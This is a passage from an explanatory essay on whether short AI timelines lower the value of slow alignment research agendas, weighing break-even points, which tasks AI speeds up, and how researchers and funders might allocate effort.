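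The break-even point depends on the value of unfinished work. In the example, it falls from 78 to 70 per cent if unfinished work is worth nothing, while a value of 3 means the slow agenda is never worse than the fast one. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that AI systems could continue an incomplete agenda, and that without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. One critic replied that short timelines still make such research less useful, perhaps by a factor of ten. Others said that AI companies might not assign their systems to an unpopular agenda, and that people would need to trust the AI doing the alignment research.

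AI is likely to speed up some slow agendas much more than others. The acceleration measured in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also tested models on research tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agenda slowed by long proofs may therefore finish much sooner than planned, but one that is slow because nobody has found the right question still needs people, and early work on that question may be the most useful thing they can hand over.

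The best mix also depends on whether the resource being allocated is labour or money. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, recommends multiplying the probability of each arrival date by how much good extra effort would do if that date is right. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, it favours dates two to ten years away. Researchers who can start immediately do the most good by focusing on the earlier dates in that range. Funders do the most good by focusing on the later ones, because they would struggle to spend very large sums well in a year or two. Forethought also warns that postponing all long-term work has drawbacks. If a funder closes a theory group in 2026 and the forecasts of early arrival turn out to be wrong, she may not be able to reassemble it in 2029.

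Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown in their forecast, but they call a pause or a much slower pace of development incredibly urgent. If governments or companies act on that advice, slow agendas will have more time to produce results than the forecast suggests. A funder who pays for campaigns to slow AI development has an extra reason to keep some slow agendas going, since they are among the best uses of the added time.
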